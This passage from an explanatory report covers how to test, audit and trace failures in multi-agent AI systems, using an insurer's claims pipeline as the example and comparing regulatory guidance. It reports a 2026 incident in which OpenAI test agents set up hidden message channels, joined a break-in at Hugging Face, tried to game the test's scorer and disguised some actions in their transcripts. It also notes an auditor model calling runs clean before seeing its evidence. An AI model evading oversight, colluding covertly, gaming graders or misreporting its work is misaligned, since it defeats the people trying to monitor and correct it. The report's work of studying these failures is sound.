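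The researchers gave the auditor 100 traces, 44 of which contained the failure under test. It flagged all 44, and it also reported problems in 33 of the other 56. Some of these were real failures of another kind, such as an assistant that told an employee HR had confirmed a transfer when HR had not. When the auditor had to follow a fixed report format, software could locate the cited evidence for 80 of its 81 findings. With a short free-text instruction, it could do so for only 42 of 87. A quotation that exists can still fail to prove the claim, so someone has to read it. (Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is a separate task with its own benchmarks.)

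The results also depend on the auditor. Grok 4.20 flagged only 18 of the 44 failures and, according to its records, sometimes declared a run clean before receiving the output of its own inspection commands.

Each repair then went through 20 new runs. The targeted failure occurred in 3 of these 100 runs, all in the discount test. The successful repairs included checking the customer's running total before every payment and including the requesting employee's permissions in the handoff.

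These 3 failures can't be fairly compared with the 44 in the audited traces, because the researchers had selected those traces to include many failures. The retests also ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without a matching set of unrepaired runs. Some comparison is possible for the spending cap, because Sol had exceeded it in 2 of 6 earlier runs. If its true rate was one in three, the probability of 20 clean runs without a repair would be (2/3)^20, or 0.03%, so the repair very probably worked. The evidence is weaker for the authority test. Two other OpenAI models had never blamed the vendor in 12 runs each with the powerful manager, so Sol might have passed without the repair.

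Some of the checks on completed work were also lenient. The system escalated all 20 contracts in the retest, but all 20 were defective, so a system that escalates every contract would get the same score. In the disclosure test, an answer counted as completed work if it contained one relevant keyword.

New audits of the 100 retest runs produced 30 further findings. The researchers classified 14 as other interaction risks, 14 as operational failures and 2 as unproven. In one recurring case, the finance agent rejected a compensation request and another agent then paid it under its own authority, with the total still below the cap. Under EAIR's rules, a repair is acceptable only if no material interaction failure remains, so the spending and discount repairs appear to fall short. After any repair, the insurer should repeat all its tests, not just the one that failed.

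### What the rates apply to

These percentages don't measure how often failures happen in systems in use. The researchers built each workplace so that the failure could happen, and the simulated customer sought compensation five times in every run, which few real customers would do. The authority runs all used the same outage and the contract runs all used the same contract, so the results could differ with others.

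Each model also had few runs, from 6 in the spending test to 24 in the contract test. GPT-5.6 Terra exceeded the cap in 2 of 6 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 70% for its rate of exceeding the cap. The tests are therefore much better evidence that these failures recur across models than that one model is safer than another.

A test's result can depend as much on the measuring method as on the system. A judge model found restricted information in 70 of the 90 answers, but a program that looked for exact copies of planted markers found it in only 32, because agents had paraphrased the rest. A program with a list of typical phrases found it in 64. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also played the simulated customer, audited the traces and ran the repaired systems, so a weakness in this model could affect several stages. The spending result doesn't have this problem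 because software read the total from the payment records.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe this question as one of validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to, gives consistent results and agrees with what happens in practice. They advise combining several kinds of evidence because no single test of these systems is good enough. EAIR is strong evidence that agents can break a shared rule while each does something locally reasonable. The insurer would need to use its own claims and agents to estimate how often that happens in its business.

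### How many runs are enough

Four of the five repairs had no failures in 20 runs. If a system fails with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* runs succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% one-sided confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a repair passes all 20 test runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 13.9%, so it could still fail about one time in seven. (Ma and colleagues give an upper limit of 16.1% because they use a two-sided interval.) A system that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row.

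| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same bound. If the insurer allows one failure, it needs 473 runs to show a failure rate below 1%. It must choose the number of runs and permitted failures beforehand, because even a poor system will eventually produce a long clean stretch. A repair or a new model version also restarts the count, since the earlier runs tested a different system.

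The runs must also be independent. Running one contract 299 times shows how reliably the agents handle that contract. Suppose the insurer runs 30 different claims ten times each, and the results for the same claim have a correlation of 0.3. The formula that converted correlated judges into independent votes then gives a rough equivalent of

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 81 independent runs

With no failures, the upper limit is about 3.6% instead of 1%. More claims would help far more than more repetitions.

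Comparing two versions of a system takes still more runs. The insurer needs about 435 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same claims through both versions can reduce this number, because differences between claims then affect both equally.

### Raising exposure in stages

The insurer can't run thousands of experiments with real money. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, which increases the possible harm gradually and combines simulations with data from actual use. For the claims system, the stages might be:

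| Stage | What the agents may do | What the insurer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Handle invented claims with a fake bank | Whether dangerous sequences can occur |
| Replay | Handle old claims with a fake bank | How the agents cope with real documents |
| Shadow operation | Handle new claims while staff make the actual decisions | How the agents cope with current claims |
| Limited use | Pay small claims after an employee approves each one | How policyholders and the bank respond |
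| Wider use | Pay larger claims with fewer approvals | Which rare failures remain |

Each stage misses something that the next one can test. In a replay, the agents cannot ask a policyholder a question that staff never asked. In shadow operation, no policyholder reacts to the agents' decisions. Limited use includes such reactions, but an employee who approves every payment may hide how often the agents would fail alone. The insurer should therefore record the agents' proposals before the employee changes them.

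Before each stage begins, the insurer should also set the conditions for moving to the next one. It might require 299 varied claims without an unapproved payment and a completion rate at least as high as its staff's. A 2% error rate is hard to judge without a human baseline, because staff might make errors in 1% of claims or in 5%. Reid and colleagues also recommend red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Red teams find failures that ordinary claims would rarely trigger, but the share of their attempts that succeed does not show how often the system would fail in ordinary use.

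### Deliberate faults at handoffs

Serious errors may be too rare to study by waiting for them, so testers can plant them, as Singh and Pawar did. Engineers call this fault injection. The insurer could run each claim twice, once normally and once with a single planted fault.

| Handoff | Planted fault | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Intake to assessment | €4,200 becomes €4,700 | The agent compares the amount with the invoice |
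| Records to assessment | The sixty-day exclusion is missing | The agent requests the full clause |
| Assessment to payment | The approval arrives twice | One payment |
| Assessment to payment | The approval belongs to another claim | No payment and an alert |
| Payment to bank | The confirmation arrives late | No second payment |

The normal run is needed because agents may make the same mistake without the planted fault, and it also reveals false alarms. For each pair of runs, the insurer records where the fault first changed another agent's output, which step stopped it and whether the claim still reached a correct decision. The insurer should also plant faults in combination, since a late confirmation may be harmless unless the payment agent also restarts.

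Where a fault enters the system can matter more than the fault itself. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in question-answering systems. An error in material that several agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over six arrangements of agents, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error given to a single agent. In the claims system, a false entry in the shared claims folder therefore deserves more tests than a false message to one agent.

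### Predicting the system from its agents

Testing every fault at every handoff soon takes a lot of resources. Yu and colleagues developed REPA, a method that measures how each agent responds to errors and uses the results to predict how those errors will affect the whole system.

Testers first run the same task with and without a planted error. A judge model scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed. From many such pairs, the method estimates how upstream changes affect an agent's input, and how a changed input affects its output. It then multiplies these effects along the chain. As an invented example, suppose the intake agent's output changes by 0.9 for each unit of change in the invoice, the assessment agent's decision changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in the intake agent's message, and the payment agent passes on whatever it receives. The predicted effect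 on the payment is

0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45

If an error can reach an agent by several routes, REPA adds up the effects of those routes. It scores four kinds of error, so it uses a small table of numbers for each agent instead of one number. The table can represent cases where a factual error in the input leads to an irrelevant answer. Unlike the formula for the share of wrong claims in a chain, REPA gives each agent its own response to errors.

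Yu and colleagues compared the predictions with new runs. REPA ranked conditions by how strongly errors would affect the final output, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, where 1 would be identical order. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted error and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47. REPA was only slightly better than direct regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26.

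The method is therefore more useful for deciding where to test or add a check than for estimating a failure rate. In one experiment, the researchers gave extra evidence to only one agent, which REPA had selected. This used 55% to 60% of the tokens needed to give it to every agent. Accuracy was slightly higher with one model, slightly lower with another and clearly lower with the third.

All three models came from the Qwen family, and the main results concern one set of questions based on Wikipedia. For one model, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. The judge that scored the changes for the main predictions also saw notes about the planted errors, which may have influenced its scores even though it was instructed to ignore them. An insurer with agents from several vendors would have to test the method again. It would also need about 100 measurements for each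 agent, the number Yu and colleagues chose as a compromise between stability and cost.

### Failures that need many rounds

Problems like the rising repair quotes appear only over many rounds, and even a second round can change the results. In EAIR's discount test, the deal summary misstated the decision in 3 of 146 cases in the first round and in 38 of 96 in the second. Not every run produced a second summary, so the two groups differ, but a test that stopped at the first summary would have missed most of these errors.

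To check for rising quotes, the insurer could simulate 100 repairs in a row, with models playing the repair firms. It should record the round in which the price first exceeds an independent index, then repeat the simulation with a different starting price, set of firms or rule for accepting quotes. Because the rounds in a simulation depend on each other, 50 simulations of 100 rounds count as 50 runs, not 5,000. If none fails, the failure rate per simulation could still be 5.8%.

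The simulated firms are the main weakness. A model told to maximise profit may bargain harder than a real firm would, while one with a vague instruction may accept any price. The insurer can compare the simulated quotes with its own records and adjust the simulation until the two are similar. This comparison does not show how firms will behave once they know that an agent reads their quotes.

### From test results to likelihood and severity

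Fault injection measures how often a fault leads to harm once it is present. The likelihood for an average claim also depends on how often the fault occurs:

likelihood = frequency of the fault × chance that it reaches the outcome

Suppose the intake agent misreads 10 of 500 old invoices, or 2%. The insurer then plants similar errors in 200 claims, and 30 of them (15%) lead to a wrong payment. The estimated likelihood is

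0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003

At 40,000 claims a year, that is 120 wrong payments. The 95% intervals are about 1.1% to 3.6% for the frequency and 11% to 21% for the chance of harm. Multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together gives a cautious range of roughly 50 to 300 payments a year. If each costs €40, the expected loss is €4,800 a year, with a range of about €2,000 to €12,000. This is precise enough to decide whether a second reading of every invoice is worth paying for.

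The same method fails for rare and serious harm. Suppose 299 tests produce no disclosure of a health note. The true rate could still be just under 1%, or almost 400 disclosures a year. At €50,000 each, the loss could approach €20 million. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the insurer should expect four disclosures and a loss of €200,000. The tests cannot distinguish between these cases. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take nearly 30,000 tests without a disclosure.

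The €50,000 severity estimate is even less certain than the rate. A test ends when the note reaches the repair firm, so it cannot show whether the firm deletes the note, passes it on or uses it against the policyholder. EAIR records whether a failure reached the outcome but not how large it was, so a cap exceeded by $1 counts the same as one exceeded by $30. The insurer has to estimate severity from past complaints, legal advice and the experience of people who handle such cases, and estimates from these sources may differ by a factor of ten.

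Likelihood can also change after launch. If customers learn that several agents will each grant a small payment, more of them will ask more than one agent, and a frequency estimated from last year's records will be too low. The insurer should therefore report a range for both likelihood and severity, note which figures come from tests and which from judgement, and update them with data from each stage.

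For the most serious failures, removing the opportunity may be better than estimating a tiny probability. The insurer can block health notes from reaching the agent that writes to repair firms, then test that separation by trying every route a note could take to the agent.

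## Finding what caused a failure

Tests estimate how often a system fails. After a real failure, the insurer has to explain one particular payment, which raises two separate questions: which agent or step caused the outcome, and which person or organisation is responsible for explaining it, making up the loss and deciding what changes.

Suppose the intake agent reads €4,200 on an invoice as €3,200, and the policyholder receives €1,000 too little. The insurer owes the money whichever agent misread the invoice. Within the company, the person who answers for the error might be the manager who launched the system without requiring a second check of the amount. Finding the faulty step helps engineers repair the system, but it doesn't show who should have made sure the step was safe.

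### Three wrong payments

The search for a cause can fail because records are missing. For example, an insurer pays €4,700 on an invoice for €4,200. Its software kept records of the approval and the transfer, but not the intake agent's message to the assessment agent. Either the intake agent misread the invoice or the assessment agent miscopied a correct figure, and the remaining records fit both explanations. Running both agents again may show which one makes this error more often, but not which one made it this time.

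Even with complete records, it may be unclear which step caused a failure. Suppose the insurer pays for a burst pipe in a house that has been empty for three months, although the policy excludes houses empty for more than sixty days. The policyholder mentioned on the claim form that the house was empty, but the intake agent left this out of its summary. The assessment agent then asked only whether the policy covers burst pipes, and the records agent replied, "Yes." A fuller message from any of the three agents could have prevented the payment, so two investigators with the same records could reasonably blame different agents.

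Sometimes a failure has no single cause. In the example of the rising repair quotes, the insurer pays €6,841 for a €4,200 repair after ten increases of 5%. Without one of those increases, the price would still be €4,200 × 1.05^9 ≈ €6,516, so most of the overpayment would remain. Every agent followed the rule for accepting quotes, and the overpayment came from applying that rule repeatedly.

### What a useful trace records

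Better records solve only the first of these problems, but the other two can't even be investigated without them. For each handoff, the insurer should record at least the following:

| Field | Example from claim 4471 |
|---|---|
| Sender | Assessment agent |
| Receiver | Payment agent |
| Instance | Copy 2 of the payment agent, with its model version |
| Principal | The insurer |
| Task | Pay the approved amount |
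| Authority | Approval for up to €4,200, valid for this claim only |
| Content received | The exact message and attachments in the payment agent's context |
| Action taken | €4,200 sent to the account on the policy |

The content received can differ from the content sent, because software may shorten a conversation or drop an attachment on the way. Each entry also needs a time and a step number, so investigators can put different agents' records in order. A full trace contains private data, including any health notes the agents handled, so the insurer has to restrict who can read it.

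It is easy to overlook which copy of an agent acted (the instance) and which person or organisation started the delegations (the principal). If three copies of the payment agent use the same password, the bank's log shows only that one of them sent the money. To find the principal, an investigator has to identify the copy, find the agent that gave it the task, and follow the delegations back to their source. Signed identity tokens can preserve the links between the copy, the agents and the principal.

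With such a trace, some errors are easy to locate. Barrak located errors by comparing each agent's saved answer with the correct one, and the insurer could likewise compare the amount after each handoff with the invoice. This works for a figure, but not for a judgement that has no agreed correct answer.

### How well software finds the faulty step

Reading long traces is slow for people, so researchers have tried using language models as judges. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, introduced the research task of automatically finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the responsible agent and step in each log. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

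Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because an agent may act many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. If the assessment agent takes six of the ten steps in processing a claim, an engineer who knows only that this agent caused the failure still has six steps to check.

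Scores on some newer tests are much higher. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines three of these tests and compares the judges with simple rules that never check one step against another.

| Test | What the method has to name | Result | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, game-playing agent | The step with an inserted error | 58.8% (GPT-4.1) | Last step with recorded reasoning: 99.7% |
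| AFTraj | The first faulty turn, while the run is still unfolding | 62.0% (trained classifier), 60.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Always the fourth turn: 25.8% |
| Aegis | The exact set of faulty agents | 20.7% (GPT-4.1) | Blame every agent: 1.5% |

The tests use different systems and set different tasks, so they don't show that step-finding improved from 14% to about 60% in a year. The first row is for an agent playing text games, so it provides little evidence about handoffs.

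Papers also define the decisive step differently. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If the intake agent misreads an invoice, the decisive step is the misreading under the first definition but the payment under the second, because the assessment agent could still have noticed the error before the money left the account. The same answer about this claim could therefore be right on one test and wrong on the other. *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and failure modes, instead of choosing a single step.

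High scores can also come from patterns that researchers leave in a test when they build it. In the game-playing runs, researchers inserted each error by adding an instruction at one step, and the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped after that step. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and both learned to rely on this pattern. The models found 99.7% to 100% of the errors, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Judges that weren't trained on these runs lost at most 9 points.

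The wording of the inserted errors also made them easy to find. A simple classifier that read each step separately found the error in all 311 runs. An insurer can't expect to find its own errors this way, because a wrong amount such as "€4,700" looks like any other until someone compares it with the invoice.

AFTraj combines 108 inserted errors with 55 natural ones that agents made on their own. The trained classifier found 77.8% of the inserted errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro found 63.9% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The classifier leads overall only because about two thirds of the errors in the test are inserted. An insurer would have more reason to choose DeepSeek, although 55 natural errors are a small sample, and the inserted and natural errors also involve different kinds of task.

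*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) proposes subtracting from a method's accuracy the accuracy of the best rule that uses only a step's position, such as "always the last step". On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 scores 50.3% and the fourth-turn rule scores 25.8%, a difference of 24.5 percentage points. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports better results than language-model judges at finding the faulty step on the 2025 test, with 79% less computing time than the fastest judge. But StepFinder uses a step's position in its score, so its advantage may not carry over to systems whose errors occur at other positions.

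The insurer can use a judge to decide which steps an employee reads first. Before relying on the judge, the insurer should test it on past failures with a known cause and compare its results with those of a rule such as "always blame the intake agent".

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Engineers can test a suspected cause with a replay. They restore the recorded state from just before the suspected step, replace that step's output and let the agents continue with a simulated bank in place of the real one. If correcting the intake agent's figure prevents the wrong payment, that is evidence that the figure helped cause it.

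One replay is weak evidence because language models can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the insurer replays the claim 20 times without any change, and 4 runs end with the correct payment. A single replay with the corrected figure would have a 20% chance of succeeding even if the correction made no difference. If 19 of 20 corrected runs succeed, the evidence that the correction matters is much stronger. The result still describes what the system tends to do, and cannot establish what would have happened on the day of the failure.

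Replays may also identify several causes or none. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that changing any one of several steps can reverse a failure. When three payments of €9,000 exceed a daily cap of €25,000, removing any one of them keeps the total within the cap, so all three count as causes. With the rising quotes, removing one increase still leaves most of the overpayment, so no single increase counts as the cause.

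A replay alone can't show whether an agent made a mistake. Stopping the payment agent in a replay always prevents a wrong payment, even if that agent acted on a valid approval. To identify a mistake, investigators first have to decide what each agent should have done with the information it had.

Rerunning the task with a corrected message also requires the original model to be available and outside systems to respond realistically. If the corrected message leads the assessment agent to ask the policyholder a new question, the old records contain no answer.

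### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, investigators had to trace a failure through a communication channel that nobody had approved. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in an internal service for software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

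Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, most of them extremely long. They could follow assignments from one agent to another by matching each message to the agents that wrote and read it. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that led back to the same coordinator.

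However, that coordinator was not the main organiser of the break-in. Another agent had prompted the search for login details. A third found some and, the next day, discovered a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data. Hundreds of agents joined after another agent reproduced the method, and one participant later gained deeper access. Removing the agent that started the main message board might not have stopped the agents from communicating, because some had begun using a different board five hours earlier.

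Connecting the attack to OpenAI required records from both companies. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and other details matched.

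Another reason individual agents were hard to identify is that many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the software service until early July, so the credential alone could not show which of them had acted. METR's team also mistook part of an agent's name for a project phase until their third visit.

### What remained uncertain

METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Most transcripts were missing some material, and individual actions had no recorded times. METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

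In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made at least one action appear different from what had happened. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two reports refer to different logs. Either way, a trace is more reliable if agents cannot alter the software that writes it.

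METR had so much material that it had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data at one point and invented differences between two datasets at another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR found no specific case of lying but was not confident it would have noticed one.

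The investigators could not rerun the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI ran new tests in which it changed the software and instructions around a model. When it used the software and instructions from its products, attempts to compromise systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests the test conditions mattered, but it does not show which change would have prevented this break-in.

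The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to cover both the misbehaviour and its root causes, including any in training. Root causes were outside the scope of METR's August investigation, so the available account of them comes from OpenAI, which attributes the incident to a combination of conditions. OpenAI reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels and probing their surroundings. It also points to impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

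### Who had to act

Explaining why people let the tests continue requires looking beyond the agents' steps. In late June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to a test whose agents were using the software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, and it rebuilt the service and erased the messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new channel the next day. OpenAI says the messages' significance was not apparent to its incident-response leaders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

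OpenAI ran the tests and had the power to stop them, so it is accountable for them even though no employee ordered the attack. It now plans to specify which teams must respond to such behaviour and who may pause the work. The insurer can do the same before launch by naming the employee who must stop payments when agents communicate in an unexpected way.

### Looking for handoffs that nobody planned

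An assessor who listed only planned handoffs would have found none between these agents, because the design kept them apart, and would have listed the software service as a tool. For each shared service, an assessor therefore also has to check whether one agent can leave anything there that another can read. In the claims system, this could include a calendar entry, a file name or an error report, as well as the contents of the claims folder.

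The insurer can test whether agents can pass information through shared services by having one agent leave a harmless marker in each service and checking whether another agent can find it. It should repeat the test after every repair, since OpenAI's agents found a new channel in one service two days after it was rebuilt.

The trace should also record everything an agent reads, including material from outside the planned handoffs. If the assessment agent mentions a price that appears nowhere in its recorded inputs, it may have invented the price or recalled it from training. The price may also have come through a channel the insurer does not know about, so someone should investigate before the payment goes out.

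## What official guidance requires

Few AI-specific rules require the insurer to keep such a trace. Data protection and insurance law apply to whatever its agents do, but most documents that discuss agents in any detail are advisory.

The wording of official guidance matters as well as its legal force. A requirement to "log every message between agents" explicitly covers handoffs, while "keep logs" covers them only by implication, so an insurer could comply with the latter by keeping four separate logs that nobody can match up.

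### Who issued what, and whom it binds

The EU AI Act is binding. It mainly addresses providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them in their work. The strictest duties apply to listed "high-risk" uses, which include risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not home insurance claims, so the claims system would probably be exempt. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not mention AI agents.

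The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice recognises risks from interacting agents. Tech Policy Press's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* calls it the first governance framework to do so, and says European standards are expected to replace it by 2027. Signing the Code is voluntary. It is for companies that supply general-purpose models, so it applies to the maker of the insurer's model but not to the insurer.

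The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the most detailed advice on handoffs. The Centre wrote it with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The guidance is non-binding and addresses governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is also voluntary. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The first version came out in January 2026. Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, added a section on multi-agent risks after feedback from more than 60 companies.

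In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. The framework predates most of today's agents and has no rule for delegation between them. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how organisations might identify agents and which standards might need to change. The draft is for a possible project and sets no requirements. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI". NCCoE has published a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more.

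Organisations can seek certification to show customers that they follow good practice. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI. It is voluntary, though a customer can demand a certificate in a contract. The certificate covers how the insurer manages AI, so it does not show that the payment agent rejects a forged approval. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a voluntary standard specifically for AI agents, and its certification includes tests of how the agents behave. UC Berkeley's 2026 agentic risk-management profile gives guidance on applying NIST's framework to agents but does not offer certification.

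### The requirements compared

In the table, "explicit" means that a requirement mentions delegation or multiple agents. "General" means that it covers AI systems or agents of any kind and may therefore apply to handoffs. The column for the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems.

| Subject | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | IMDA | NIST framework | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
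| Permissions | Explicit: delegations expire and leave a record | Explicit: authority does not transfer by default | General: prevent unauthorised access | General: resist unauthorised interference | Silent on an AI system's access rights |
| Records | Explicit: unified logs of exchanges between agents | General: log actions, decisions and interactions | General: document risks and how staff manage them | General: automatic event logs | General: event logs |
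| Human oversight | Explicit: for high stakes, a person and several agents approve | General: approval at significant checkpoints | General: define and document oversight | General: people can override or stop the system | General: set objectives for responsible use |
| Testing | Explicit: red teaming with several agents | General: test accuracy and tool use, with an explicit warning that separate tests can miss joint behaviour | General: test before and during use | General: test against measures set in advance | General: verify and validate |
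| Responsibility | General: assign responsibility for errors | Explicit: tie each agent to a supervising agent, person or department | General: define roles | General: separate duties for providers and deployers | General: allocate roles, including those of suppliers |

Every explicit requirement in the table comes from a voluntary document. The closest provision in the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand errors that arise from interaction with people "or other systems". That phrase covers other agents, but the Act does not specify what a provider has to do about them.

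### Passing on authority

The Five Eyes agencies and IMDA both recommend giving each agent the least access it needs, but they differ on delegation. IMDA advises that an agent's authority should generally be "non-transferable". The Five Eyes agencies accept delegation under conditions, and would prohibit agents from "initiating unapproved delegation without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains".

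That sentence could mean that every delegation needs approval, or that an unapproved one is allowed as long as it expires and leaves a record. Under the second reading, the assessment agent could start a helper and give it access to policy files for ten minutes without asking anyone. An insurer that adopts the rule has to choose between the two readings.

IMDA's word "non-transferable" clearly rules out the assessment agent handing its own credential to the records agent, but it can be read to allow a server to issue the records agent a new, narrower token for the task. IMDA recognises that current identity systems do not handle "recursive delegation", in which agents start further agents, well, and it presents its advice as interim practice.

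IMDA also says that employees should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A claims clerk with a payment limit of €2,000, for example, could not set up a payment agent with a limit of €10,000. This is attenuation at the first step of the chain. For later steps, the agencies advise organisations to set privileges separately for each sub-task and to revoke elevated rights as soon as the sub-task ends. They do not state the general rule that a delegation may never widen authority.

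Both documents recommend a central register of agents, and the agencies would deny access to any agent not in it. A sub-agent that exists for thirty seconds would then have to be registered before it could open a file.

This guidance can lead to more handoffs. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA warns against a single "all-powerful" agent and prefers several with narrow roles. The agencies also recommend separate agents for separate functions. An insurer that follows this advice limits what any one agent can do, but four agents have twelve possible one-way connections between them. The agencies therefore add that organisations should place "strict boundaries and operational controls" on handoffs. IMDA warns that agents that share context and memory are more likely to expose sensitive data.

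### Records that lead back to a person

The agencies ask that all interactions between agents be recorded in unified audit logs that agents cannot alter. If an agent asks to delete a log, a person should review the request before anything is deleted. IMDA also asks that the logs record the capacity in which an agent acts. For example, when the records agent opens a file, the log should show whether it was acting on its own schedule or for a particular employee.

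NIST's project has a similar aim. It would examine how logs can connect an action to the agent that performed it and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months. The logs are meant for purposes such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, but the Act does not settle whether they must include handoffs between agents. An auditor could argue that they must, because risks arise at handoffs. A provider could argue that logging each agent's inputs and outputs is enough.

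### How much a person has to approve

The documents differ most on human approval. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The claims system handles bank accounts and health notes, so on this advice the insurer should not run it in its present form, even if its staff approve every payment.

The same document nevertheless recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well for those with high stakes. One way to reconcile this advice with the introduction is to treat the approvals as a safeguard in case an agent's work turns out to be riskier than planned. The agencies do ask for controls that stop agents from moving from low-risk tasks to higher-risk ones on their own. But an organisation could also cite the passage on high stakes to justify a system that the introduction advises against.

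IMDA is less strict. It considers continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale and asks for approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions. Its examples include payments, but elsewhere it describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount.

The difference is considerable for the insurer. With 40,000 claims a year and 250 working days, its staff would have to approve 160 payments a day. At three minutes each, that takes

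160 × 3 = 480 minutes

or one employee's entire eight-hour day. If a threshold of €5,000 left one payment in ten for approval, the work would take 48 minutes. The other 144 payments would go out without anyone looking at them first.

Two of IMDA's case studies show how organisations have drawn this line. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, whether the action can be undone and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos can check its simplest cases afterwards because those actions can be undone, but the insurer cannot count on getting a payment back.

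Bank of Singapore's agents read customers' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth, but they make no decisions. An insurer could similarly have its agents prepare claims for staff to decide. This would follow the agencies' advice more closely, although the agents would still read sensitive files.

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires that people be able to understand the systems' limits, disregard their output and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The Act does not generally require approval of each action, so a deployer with a trained supervisor and a working stop control might comply while ignoring the agencies' advice to obtain approval before every high-impact action.

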